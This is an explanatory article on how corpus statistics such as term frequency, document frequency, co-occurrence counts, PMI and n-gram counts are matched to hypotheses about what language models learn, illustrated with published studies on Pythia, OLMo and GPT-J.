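# Choosing a Corpus Statistic to Test What a Language Model Learned

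## What a corpus statistic can say about a trained model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers produce one mainly by pretraining, in which they run the network over a very large collection of text, called the corpus, and adjust the network's parameters after each batch so that the text that came next gets a higher probability. Nobody enters facts by hand, so if a finished model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that ability came from something in the corpus. Researchers who want to know what it was usually start by counting what appears in the corpus.

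A corpus statistic is a number that anyone with the training text can compute without running the model. Examples include how often a word occurs, how many documents contain it, how often two names appear together, how far that exceeds chance, and whether an exact string is present. Each suits a different learning hypothesis, which is a claim about what the model acquired from the text, such as a fact, an association, a rule or a memorised string. It is easy to pick a statistic that doesn't suit the hypothesis and hard to notice the mistake, because names that are common by one count tend to be common by the others.

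### What the model trains on

A language model is pretrained on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer, a program that the developers fix before training starts, cuts the text into these tokens. The open English corpus described in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) holds about 2.3 trillion words by the Unicode standard's rules, but about 3.1 trillion tokens by the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models. Infini-gram, a search index for web-scale corpora, matches tokens, so a capital letter or a leading space changes what it finds. The counts in *Counting Clues* (2025), which compares a simple probabilistic method with a language model on medical diagnoses, therefore combine several spellings and spacings of each diagnosis.

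A document is whatever the builders of the corpus stored as one item, such as a web page, a court opinion, a book or a chat log. Document sizes vary widely. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB corpus of the same name, built from 22 sources. Its average Wikipedia document is 1.1 KiB (a little over a thousand characters), while the average item in one of its book collections is 538 KiB. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) used counting and search tools on ten corpora and found that the longest document in the Pile is an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences, 28 million tokens long. Any two names in that encyclopedia appear in the same document, even if they are thousands of pages apart.

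Developers cut the stream of tokens into training sequences of fixed length. Pythia, a suite of models trained on the Pile, used sequences of 2,048 tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Two names at opposite ends of a long document fall into different sequences, so the model never processes them together, but a count by document still includes the pair. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted pairs of names both ways for OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma. Counts by training sequence plotted against counts by document gave a line with a slope of 0.94, so the document counts were slightly high, but both methods ranked the pairs in almost the same order. This suggests that document counts work well for well-known facts in mostly short web pages. The error could be much larger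 for names that appear together mainly in books.

Models also train on some text more than once. Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to sources they considered good, so a full pass over the Pile includes three passes over Wikipedia. Elazar and colleagues found that more than 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates, which they attribute to this oversampling. Removing the duplicates before counting makes the count a less accurate record of what the model processed. Training can also leave out part of the corpus. Pythia's training stopped at about 300 billion tokens, while the Pile contains 334 billion with the same tokenizer. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who studies the effect of the data to count with the data loaders they released, which reproduce the batches as the models received them.

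### Why the corpus has to match the model

All of this requires the training text, which most developers don't release. Soldaini and colleagues point out that commercial companies disclose little or nothing about their corpora. Even companies that let anyone download a model's parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, often withhold the data. A researcher could still count occurrences in another web corpus and hope that it resembles the missing one. That might be enough to establish that "France" is more common than "Arcturus", but it can't show whether a particular sentence was in the training text.

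These tests rely on corpora whose matching models are also public. The Pile was used to train GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and the 16 Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion. Dolma was used to train OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Pythia also provides the order of the training data and 154 checkpoints per model, which are copies saved during training. A researcher can therefore count only the text that came before a given checkpoint, since later text cannot explain how that checkpoint behaved.

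Newer releases include more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) came with every intermediate checkpoint and two versions of the pretraining data, a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that the models trained on. The mix is the one to count in, since it can repeat some of the pool and leave out the rest. Counting only in the mix still misses two later stages of the base models' training, which used another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the models could handle. For researchers with less computing power, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters in November 2026. All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which nobody outside the companies can repeat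 the counts.

### From hypothesis to count to outcome

A hypothesis about what a language model learned implies that some part of its training text mattered. A researcher with access to both the model and its corpus can test the hypothesis by choosing a statistic that counts that text, or something close to it. The researcher then compares the counts for many words or facts with a measure of the model, such as its accuracy, the probability it assigns to an answer, or some property of its internal representations.

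Merullo and colleagues tested the hypothesis that a model encodes a relation in a simple, linear way if the training text mentions its facts often enough. Each fact had a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). They couldn't search trillions of tokens for every possible wording of every fact, so they counted the training sequences that contained both the subject and the object. For each relation, they fitted a linear function to approximate how the model gets from subject to object. They then measured how often they could use this function to edit the model's representation of a subject and change the object it gave, for example so that it had Miles Davis playing the guitar instead of the trumpet. The score on this test correlated at 0.82 with the average number of sequences containing both subject and object, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and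 0.59 for counts of the object alone. If the fame of the names explained the whole correlation, the single-name counts should have correlated about as strongly, so the difference is some evidence for the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about text that mentions a fact, but the count includes any text that contains both names. Many documents containing "France" and "Paris" are about fashion or football. Merullo and colleagues relied on earlier work by Elsahar and colleagues, which found that the presence of both subject and object is a fairly accurate sign that the text expresses the fact. Merullo and colleagues were less sure about a further set of eight commonsense relations. One of these pairs "researching history" with "historian", and a model can surely learn what a historian is from text that never uses the first phrase. The correlation for this set was only 0.42, which could mean either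 that repetition matters less for common sense than for facts, or that it matters just as much and the count misses most of the relevant text.

A correlation between a corpus count and a model's performance tests a hypothesis only to the extent that the count tracks the text the hypothesis is about. If the count also rises with something else that helps the model, such as how famous the names are, a false hypothesis can appear confirmed. A true hypothesis can appear refuted if the count leaves out most of the relevant text. A larger sample fixes neither problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong relationship.

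Even a faithful count may fail to separate rival explanations. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is the larger country. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the training corpus mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. A model might choose the name that is more common in its training text, or the name in a certain position in the question, or it might in effect compare the areas. Chan and colleagues gave each hypothesis its own predictor and fitted them to the model's choices:

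- for frequency, the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, taken up to the checkpoint in question and summed over aliases (other names for the same entity, such as "U.S.A." for the United States);
- for position, a constant preference for the first or last name, which they could isolate because they asked about every pair in both orders;
- for a real comparison, the logarithm of the ratio of the true areas.

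Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between area and frequency on logarithmic scales. A model that picks the more common name will therefore often be right, and its accuracy will look like knowledge of geography. Asking which country is *smaller* separates the two explanations, because the more common name is then usually wrong. Across nine comparison tasks of this sort, frequency was the strongest predictor of the model's choices in eight of the "smaller" versions at the earliest public checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B. A frequency count is well suited to testing a claim about frequency against the alternatives, but finding out whether frequency *caused* the choices requires experiments on the training data.

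### Six statistics in one invented corpus

The main statistics can give completely different results for the same text. A made-up corpus of 1,000,000 documents illustrates this with three pairs of names: Paris and France (a capital and its country), Rome and France (a capital and the wrong country), and Arcturus and Boötes (a star and its constellation).

| Subject and object | Documents with subject | Documents with object | Documents with both |
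|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 20,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| France, Rome | 20,000 | 10,000 | 400 |
| Arcturus, Boötes | 50 | 40 | 20 |

**Term frequency**, or unigram frequency, is the number of times a word or name occurs in the corpus. **Document frequency** is the number of documents that contain it at least once. Suppose Arcturus occurs 400 times across 50 documents, with 351 of those occurrences in a star catalogue and one in each of the other 49 documents. Another star that occurs once in each of 400 documents has the same term frequency but eight times the document frequency. The two stars are equivalent under the claim that a model handles a name better the more often it has processed it, but very different under the claim that a model needs to see a name in many different contexts.

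A **co-occurrence count** is the number of text units that contain both of two terms. In the invented corpus the unit is the document, and the last column gives counts of 6,000 for France and Paris, 400 for France and Rome, and 20 for Arcturus and Boötes. Researchers can choose other units, and Roche (2019) observes in *How to define co-occurrence in different domains of study?* that research fields define co-occurrence differently. *Scalable Methods for Calculating Term Co-Occurrence Frequencies* (2020) allows for counting terms anywhere in the same document or only within a set distance of each other. Infini-gram counts co-occurrences within at most 1,000 tokens. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) uses a window of five words on a corpus whose documents average nearly 2,000 words. If a long document mentions France only at the start and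 Paris only at the end, it counts for the pair under the whole-document rule but not under the narrower ones.

The co-occurrence count roughly matches how often the corpus states the fact for France and Paris, but it is far too high for France and Rome. France and Rome appear together in 400 documents, twenty times as many as Arcturus and Boötes, though possibly none of the 400 calls Rome the capital of France. Both names are common, so they often appear in the same document by chance.

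**Pointwise mutual information (PMI)** corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two terms occur together than they would if they were independent. For subject *s* and object *o*, with *N* documents in all,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(s,o)=\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}=\log_2\frac{N\cdot \mathrm{count}(s,o)}{\mathrm{count}(s)\cdot \mathrm{count}(o)}$$

France is in 2% of the million documents and Paris in 1.5%. If the two were independent, they would share 0.03% of the documents, or 300. They share 6,000, which is 20 times as many, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of 20, or 4.32 bits. Each additional bit doubles the ratio. France and Rome would share 200 documents by chance and actually share 400, so their PMI is 1 bit. Arcturus and Boötes would share 0.002 documents by chance. They share 20, which is 10,000 times as many, so their PMI is 13.29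 bits.

Ranking the pairs by PMI reverses the order and puts the rarest pair first, because PMI measures how exclusive an association is and can be very high for a pair that appears together in only a handful of documents. A model doesn't necessarily know the constellation of Arcturus better than the capital of France, since France and Paris appear together in the training text 300 times as often as Arcturus and its constellation.

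**Conditional probability** is a close relative. The probability of the object given the subject is the share of the subject's documents that also contain the object:

$$P(o\mid s)=\frac{\mathrm{count}(s,o)}{\mathrm{count}(s)}$$

| Subject and object | Co-occurrence count | PMI (bits) | P(object given subject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | 6,000 | 4.32 | 0.30 |
| France, Rome | 400 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
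| Arcturus, Boötes | 20 | 13.29 | 0.40 |

Conditional probability ranks the pairs in the same order as PMI, but the top two are almost tied because it ignores how rare the object is. It also depends on direction, since 30% of the documents with France contain Paris, while 40% of those with Paris contain France. The 0.30 counts whole documents, with the two words in any order and at any distance, so it is not the probability that the next word after "France" is "Paris".

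Claims about the next word require an **n-gram count**, the number of times an exact sequence of *n* tokens occurs. The string "Arcturus is in Boötes" never occurs in the invented corpus, which is enough to reject the claim that the model memorised this sentence from the corpus. The zero count has almost no bearing on whether the model learned the fact, because any of the 20 shared documents may word it differently ("the brightest star in Boötes is Arcturus"). A search for the exact string would also miss any other documents that use an alias for Arcturus, such as Alpha Boötis, or spell Boötes without the dots.

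The invented 20 is close to a real figure. Merullo and colleagues report that stars and their constellations appear together about 21 times on average in Dolma. When they gave OLMo-7B five worked examples in the prompt, it named the right constellation 84% of the time, but it scored only 44% on the editing test for this relation. A researcher would judge 21 too few from the editing score but plenty from the accuracy, so the outcome measure has to fit the hypothesis just as the count does.

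The most direct pairings of statistic and hypothesis are these.

| Statistic | What it counts | Hypothesis it fits most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | Every occurrence of a word or name | The model favours, or does better with, words that occur often in its training text |
| Document frequency | Documents that contain the word or name at least once | The model does better with names that many separate documents mention |
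| Co-occurrence count | Text units that contain both terms | The model learns a fact better the more often the text states it |
| PMI | Co-occurrence relative to what independence would give, as a logarithm | The model associates two terms more strongly than their separate frequencies would explain |
| Conditional probability | The share of the subject's text units that also contain the object | The subject acts as a cue for this object |
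| N-gram count | Occurrences of one exact token sequence | The model reproduces a string, or predicts the next token from the few before it |

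## Term frequency and the hypothesis that models favour familiar words

Term frequency is the easiest corpus statistic to compute. Researchers have used it to test at least three different learning hypotheses:

- Representation: a model forms a more accurate internal representation of a word it processes often, so it does better on any task that involves the word.
- Preference: a model gives frequent words a higher probability as answers, whether or not they are correct.
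- Recall: a model reproduces answers from its training text instead of working them out, and the text contains more ready-made answers about common words.

All three hypotheses predict that a model will score higher on questions about common words, so a high score on those questions doesn't show which is correct. The difference matters because, if the recall hypothesis is true, a good score on an arithmetic test is poor evidence that the model can do arithmetic. Under the preference hypothesis, the model gets some questions right only because the answer happens to be a common word.

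### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. These models date from 2021 and are weak by current standards, so the study now matters mostly for its method.

The prompts were questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually preceded by 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. Both numbers ranged from 0 to 99, which gave 10,000 multiplication problems and 10,000 addition problems. The researchers then counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, averaged the model's accuracy over all the problems that contain it, and compared the most common tenth of the numbers with the least common tenth:

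$$\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{most frequent }10\%)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{least frequent }10\%)$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 25.5% of the multiplication problems right, and its accuracy was 69.2 percentage points higher on problems with common numbers than on problems with rare ones. It was over 20 points more accurate on problems with 24 than on problems with the less common 23. Even the rarest of these numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so they are rare only relative to the others.

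Razeghi and colleagues also counted how often two numbers occur within five words of each other (joint counts). They computed these counts for the two operands (24 and 18) and for one operand with the correct answer (24 and 432).

| Task, with two solved examples | Accuracy | Gap by one operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 25.5% | 69.2 points | 83.9 points | 87.0 points |
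| Addition | 80.6% | 29.2 points | 32.1 points | 44.5 points |

The gap is widest when the count includes the answer. This could reflect recall, since text with 24 close to 432 is more likely to state the product, but a gap based on pairs would probably be wider than one based on single numbers under any of the hypotheses. The top tenth of problems ranked by single-number frequency includes some that pair a common number with a rare one, while the top tenth ranked by pair frequency consists mostly of problems in which both numbers are common.

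The researchers found gaps on most of their other tasks too. When they replaced the word "times" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to infer the operation from two examples, accuracy fell to 2.0% with a gap of 10.2 points. For converting minutes to seconds, with 16 examples, accuracy was 58.4% and the gap was 87.5 points, here based on how often the number occurs near the word for the unit. The exception was converting decades to years, where GPT-J was right 99.6% of the time with eight examples and the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model generalised because the task only requires appending a zero, but they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

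These gaps are hard to compare across tasks because average accuracy limits how large a gap can be. If a model is right 99.6% of the time, its accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers can't be below 96%, so the gap can't exceed 4 points. If it is right 2.0% of the time, its accuracy on the most common tenth can't be above 20%, so the gap can't exceed 20 points. The 10.2-point gap for "#" is therefore about half the largest possible gap, even though it looks small next to 69.2.

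### Why the gap fits several explanations

GPT-J may have represented common numbers better. It may have favoured common numbers as answers, and those answers would often be right if the products of common numbers are also common. Or it may have reproduced products from the many multiplication tables and worked problems on the web, in which common numbers presumably appear more often.

The gap could also arise entirely from differences in difficulty, because people write small and round numbers more often than others, and those numbers are easier to multiply. A model with a general but unreliable method of multiplication would do better with 10 and 20 than with 67 and 89 even if its corpus contained all four equally often. Comparing 24 with 23 removes most of the difference in size, but 24 still has more factors and appears as a product in the tables that children learn.

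Razeghi and colleagues tested the hypothesis that models recall whole equations. They confirmed that accuracy rises with how often all three numbers of an equation occur together, then removed the triples with average accuracy above 85% as probably memorised. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on the frequency of the operands, so recall probably doesn't explain everything. However, the test is fairly weak because high accuracy is not a reliable sign of memorisation. The filter also removes any problems that the model solved by calculating, and it keeps any whose answers the model had memorised imperfectly.

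They also acknowledged the representation hypothesis, that a model might be able to multiply but represent rare numbers in a way that doesn't work with its method. They doubted this because the model had processed even the rarest numbers millions of times, and they argued that a model that can't recognise numbers lacks numerical reasoning anyway. The second argument is about what to call the failure and doesn't help find its cause. They made no causal claim and warned that their study might not have removed every confounder.

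Other experiments could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Give the model tasks that need the number but no multiplication, such as naming the number after it | More errors on rare numbers here too |
| Preference | Compare the frequency of the model's wrong answers with that of the right ones | The wrong answers are usually the more common numbers |
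| Recall | Match problems by operand frequency and difficulty, with the full equation in the corpus for only half of them | Higher accuracy on the equations in the corpus |
| Easier numbers | Retrain the model on text with the number frequencies changed | The same numbers stay easy |

### The gap across checkpoints and model sizes

Biderman and colleagues repeated the multiplication and addition tests on the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. For each checkpoint, they counted only the text that the model had processed by then. Because these models were trained on the same data in the same order, differences between them are easier to attribute to size than differences between GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

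Models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly on arithmetic even late in training and with up to 16 solved examples. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy correlated with term frequency only after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through. For multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most and least common operands widened as training continued. Trivia questions showed a similar pattern, although the statistic there was how often the names in the question and answer appeared together.

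Biderman and colleagues concluded that the correlation is an emergent property of larger models, meaning one that smaller models lack. The smaller models' low accuracy may explain at least part of this difference. A model that gets almost every problem wrong can't show much of an accuracy gap between common and rare numbers, however sensitive it is to frequency. The Pythia results do show that as larger models learned to multiply, they improved more on common operands. The same pattern would appear if common operands were easier to multiply.

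### Early predictions and the unigram distribution

A model that can't yet answer questions still assigns a probability to every word, so probability is a better outcome measure than accuracy for small models and early checkpoints. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2021) used probability to study four models with 37 to 109 million parameters, all trained on books and Wikipedia articles. Two were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes words one at a time. The other two followed the designs of GPT-2 and BERT, which are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

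In "Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models", Chang and Bergen tracked 611 words from a standard list of words that young children learn. At about 200 points during training, they measured each word's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word in sentences where it belonged. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to its lowest level.

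The logarithm of a word's frequency explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when the models learned it. For children, a word's frequency in the speech they hear explained about 1%. The first words all the models learned included "the" and "and", and the last included "giraffe" and "popsicle".

This fits the representation hypothesis, since more practice with a word should lead to earlier learning. But a model could also lower its surprisal for "the" by giving "the" a high probability everywhere, without learning anything about where it belongs. Chang and Bergen checked for this by comparing the models' predictions with the unigram distribution, which ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the corpus. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With *u*(*w*)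 as the unigram probability of token *w* and *p*(*w* | context) as the model's, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_w u(w)\,\log_2\frac{u(w)}{p(w\mid\text{context})}$$

Averaged over about 16,000 passages, the divergence between the models' predictions and the word counts fell early in training for all four models and then rose again. The predictions first came to roughly match the word counts, then the counts of adjacent word pairs, and later used more of the context.

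The word "lollipop" shows why this supports the preference hypothesis in particular. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary. In this study that gave every word a surprisal of about 14.9 bits, equivalent to a random choice among roughly 30,000 tokens. A model that follows the unigram distribution gives a word that makes up one in a million tokens of the corpus a surprisal of 19.9 bits, so it predicts that word worse than it did before training. This happened to "lollipop" in one of the LSTMs. A general preference for common words would make a model worse at predicting "lollipop" in sentences that contain it, but better representations or recall would not.

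### Choosing the larger of two countries

A preference for common words could also affect questions that have a correct answer. Chan and colleagues combined their three predictors (frequency, position and true value) in a logistic regression. For names 1 and 2, in the order of the question, it has the form

$$P(\text{model picks name 1})=\sigma\!\left(b+w_f\log\frac{c_1}{c_2}+w_v\log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

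Here *c* is the number of mentions, *v* is the true value, *b* is the preference for a position, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitted weights *w* measure the influence of frequency and of the true value.

The base-10 log ratio of France to Brazil is 0.50 for mentions and −1.19 for area. A model that went by frequency would therefore choose France, while one that went by area would choose Brazil, so this pair helps distinguish the two explanations. France and Germany have almost equal counts, with a log ratio of about −0.01, so frequency alone would give a model almost no basis for choosing between them.

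The researchers fitted the regression on four fifths of the data and checked how often it predicted the model's choices in the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. They then removed one predictor at a time and refitted. The fall in accuracy is that predictor's drop-one accuracy. If the full regression predicts 80% of the choices and the version without frequency predicts 65%, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 15 points. Accuracy here is how often the regression predicts the model's choices, whether or not those choices are correct. The predictor with the largest drop at a checkpoint defines the dominant phase.

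How often a model picks the larger country doesn't show whether it is comparing areas or favouring familiar names, because a country's area and its mentions have a correlation of 0.62. Accuracy alone would suggest that three OLMo-2 checkpoints had the same partial knowledge of geography. The 13B model chose the right country 68.2% of the time after both 17 billion and 999 billion tokens of training, but the true areas became the best predictor of its choices only at around the second point. The 7B model reached 68.0% after 17 billion tokens and never got to the stage of comparing areas.

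Drop-one accuracy has its own weakness when predictors are correlated. If frequency and area overlap, removing one lowers accuracy only slightly because the other partly replaces it, so a small drop doesn't prove that a predictor is irrelevant. The questions about the *smaller* country also help with this problem.

### What the training text changes

To find out what produces the preference for common names, Chan and colleagues trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens of text from the OLMo-2 corpus. Models this small don't learn to compare countries from natural text, so the researchers mixed in synthetic sentences that state which of two countries is larger. They varied the share of these sentences and observed up to three phases:

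| Share of synthetic text | Frequency | Position in the question | True areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Dominates until the end | Never matter |
| 0.1% | Same | Dominates for a short period | Matter from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | No such phase | Matter within the first 1,000 steps |

The model could have memorised every comparison in the synthetic sentences. In a further run, the researchers withheld a random fifth of the country pairs from the synthetic text and tested the model on those pairs only. The true areas became about as important for these pairs as for pairs in the training text. The model can't have recalled the answers to the withheld comparisons, but it had still read about each country in other comparisons, so it may have learned a rough ranking of countries by size.

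The frequency phase was almost identical whatever the share of synthetic text, which suggested that it came from the natural text. Mentions of countries in that text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few names are very common and most are rare. In the ordinary mixture, the most-mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least-mentioned one. The researchers then selected passages and generated synthetic sentences to make the counts for all countries roughly equal, which reduced the ratio to 11.

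For questions about area and GDP, the frequency phase became much weaker when the natural text was uniform, and it nearly disappeared when the synthetic text was uniform as well. The models also learned the correct comparison soonest in that condition. This is much better evidence for the preference hypothesis than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the frequencies and the models' choices changed with them.

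One complication is that evening out the counts also changes the topics of the text, because it means choosing different passages, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar. Another is that, for questions about which of two people was born later, the strength of the frequency phase depended on the distribution in the synthetic sentences. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because natural text mentions people much less often than countries.

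Some of the preference remained at the end of training, when models trained on Zipfian text were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common of the two names. Poor representations of rare names alone would not explain this, because they should make a question about one common and one rare country about equally hard whichever is the answer.

### The same phases in larger models

Chan and colleagues examined 26 checkpoints for each of four sizes of OLMo-2, which trained on natural text without the synthetic sentences. In the country-area task, all four models began with a frequency phase, followed by a position phase. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never left the position phase. The true areas became the best predictor at about 1 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 400 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model, which finished at 84.5% accuracy.

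At the largest model's first public checkpoint, frequency was the dominant predictor in seven of the nine "larger" versions of the tasks, as well as in the eight "smaller" ones already mentioned. The model had trained on 9 billion tokens by then, so the preference could have been stronger earlier. The researchers reran the first 1,000 training steps of the smallest model and found that frequency dominated most of the nine tasks within 200 steps.

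Asking about each pair in both orders confirmed the position phase. At 84 billion tokens, when asked which of two people was born more recently, the largest model picked whichever name came second for 72.5% of pairs. At the end of this stage of training, it chose the right country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs in the area task.

The evidence for these larger models is only correlational. Nobody retrained a model with 32 billion parameters on uniform text, so the claim that the Zipfian distribution *causes* its early frequency phase relies on the experiments with small models. The claim is plausible because the phases occur in a similar order in small and large models. Comparing two names is also an unusually simple task, and it isn't clear how much the preference matters when a model can choose from its whole vocabulary.

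### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

Term frequency can also describe how well a whole corpus matches a test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, did this with unigram cross-entropy. For every word *w* in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), let *Q*(*w*) be its share of the words in the benchmark and *P*(*w*) its share of the words in the corpus. Then

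$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P)=-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

A lower unigram cross-entropy means the benchmark's words are more common in the corpus. If one corpus contained every benchmark word twice as often as another corpus of the same size, its cross-entropy would be one bit lower.

Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes, from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters, on samples of up to four web corpora. On each of ten benchmarks, the corpora with lower cross-entropy gave higher scores. General differences in corpus quality alone don't explain this, because C4, an older collection, beat two newer and more highly regarded corpora on two commonsense benchmarks, and its cross-entropy was lower on exactly those two. However, four corpora are very few for a correlation, and they differ in much more than their word counts. The researchers describe the result as an association.

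The researchers then held the source corpus constant and kept only the documents that best matched the words of seven benchmarks. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, keeping the best-matching fifth of the documents lowered the cross-entropy from 11.32 to 10.93 bits, making the benchmark words about 30% more common on average. A model with 1.34 billion parameters trained on this subset averaged 61.9% on the seven benchmarks, compared with 59.1% for one trained on a random subset with the same number of training tokens. On four benchmarks they hadn't used for the selection, the average rose only from 42.6% to 43.4%, a gain within the variation between training runs.

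The gain could have come from recall of test questions copied in the corpus. To check this, Kim and colleagues removed documents that shared a 13-word sequence with the test questions from DCLM, another of the corpora, then repeated the selection and training. The improvement fell from 4.13 points to 3.40. Exact copies therefore account for little of the gain, although this search would miss paraphrased questions.

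These results are a reason for some caution when comparing benchmark scores between models trained on different corpora. Part of a difference in scores may come from how well each corpus matches the test's vocabulary. This is particularly likely for multiple-choice tests that take the most probable option as the model's answer, since the scoring then depends directly on word probabilities.

These results don't show that word frequencies alone cause the higher scores. The filter selects whole documents, and documents that share a benchmark's vocabulary probably also share its subjects and style. Kim and colleagues propose testing paraphrased benchmarks to find out how much the exact words matter. Unigram cross-entropy also can't establish that a model learned a particular fact or grammatical rule, because shuffling every word in the corpus would not change its value. It did not rank the corpora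 correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

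## Document frequency and page views as measures of breadth of exposure

Shuffling every word in a corpus would leave all the term frequencies unchanged, but it would raise the document frequency of most words, because occurrences of the same word tend to cluster in the same documents. A page that mentions Arcturus once is probably about astronomy and likely to mention it again. In the invented corpus, Arcturus occurs 400 times in only 50 documents. If those occurrences fell at random among a million documents of similar length, nearly all would be in different documents, and the document frequency would be close to 400.

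Document frequency divided by term frequency is a simple index of clustering. It is 1 for a word that never occurs twice in the same document and 0.125 for Arcturus. Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006), in *Contextual Diversity, Not Word Frequency, Determines Word-Naming and Lexical Decision Times*, calculated this ratio for English words in three corpora. The correlations between pairs of corpora were 0.36 to 0.49, so clustering is partly a stable property of a word and doesn't depend only on which texts a corpus includes.

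Duplicated pages inflate both counts. Suppose 99 websites copy the star catalogue that contains 351 of the mentions of Arcturus. The document frequency rises from 50 to 149 and the term frequency from 400 to 35,149, although nobody has written anything new about the star. Document frequency limits the effect of repetition within a page, but not of copying the whole page. Whether to remove duplicates before counting depends on the hypothesis, because copies add to the amount of text the model processed but not to the number of different contexts.

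### Contextual diversity in human readers

Document frequency suits the hypothesis that a model learns more about a word or fact from seeing it in separate contexts than from seeing it repeated in the same one. The idea comes from research on reading. People recognise common words faster than rare ones, and most theories attributed this to how many times they had read each word. Adelman and colleagues suspected that the number of contexts mattered instead, because memory research had found that repeating an item helps little if the time and context stay the same. They measured a word's "contextual diversity" by its document frequency, the number of passages that contain it.

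They compared the two counts on six sets of response times from younger and older adults, who either read words aloud or decided whether a string of letters was a word. For each count, they calculated how much of the variation in response times it explained beyond the other count and controls such as word length. For document frequency, this unique contribution is

$$\Delta R^2=R^2(\text{controls, term freq., document freq.})-R^2(\text{controls, term freq.})$$

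Document frequency made a unique contribution to predicting response times in all 18 combinations of dataset and corpus, and people always responded faster to words that appeared in more passages. Term frequency made a unique contribution in only six, and its effect there was in the opposite direction. Among words that appeared in the same number of passages, people responded slightly more slowly to those that occurred more often.

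| Corpus | Average passage length | Unique contribution of document frequency, across six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| School texts (TASA) | 286 tokens | 0.09% to 0.64% |
| Brown corpus | 2,030 tokens | 0.19% to 2.37% |
| British National Corpus | 26,892 tokens | 0.91% to 5.69% |

In every dataset, the contribution was smallest for the corpus with the shortest passages and largest for the one with the longest. Clustering would explain this, since a word has little room to recur in a 286-token passage, though the corpora also differ in size and content. The contributions are small because the two counts are highly correlated. To tell the two hypotheses apart on a corpus of mostly short web pages, a researcher would probably need thousands of words, or words chosen because their two counts diverge.

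Adelman and colleagues also considered whether document frequency might just be a less noisy estimate of how often people read a word, since one odd passage can greatly inflate a term frequency. They randomly split each corpus in half 100 times. Term frequency in one half predicted term frequency in the other slightly better than document frequency did, which counts against this explanation.

A language model might not resemble a human reader in this respect, because training can adjust its parameters for every occurrence of a word. A similar effect is still plausible, because once a name has appeared in a training sequence, the model can use that mention to predict the next one, so the later mention probably changes the parameters less.

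### Varied contexts in synthetic training data

Variety and repetition are hard to separate in natural text because famous names have more of both. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided the problem by generating biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six facts about each person, such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

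The model processed each biography about 540 times when there was one per person. With five versions per person and the same total amount of training, it processed each version about 108 times.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the untrained half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
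| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

Extra repetition did not make up for the lack of variety. A model of 682 million parameters processed a single biography of each person 1,350 times and still answered almost no questions about the untrained half correctly, even though it predicted the facts almost perfectly within the biographies.

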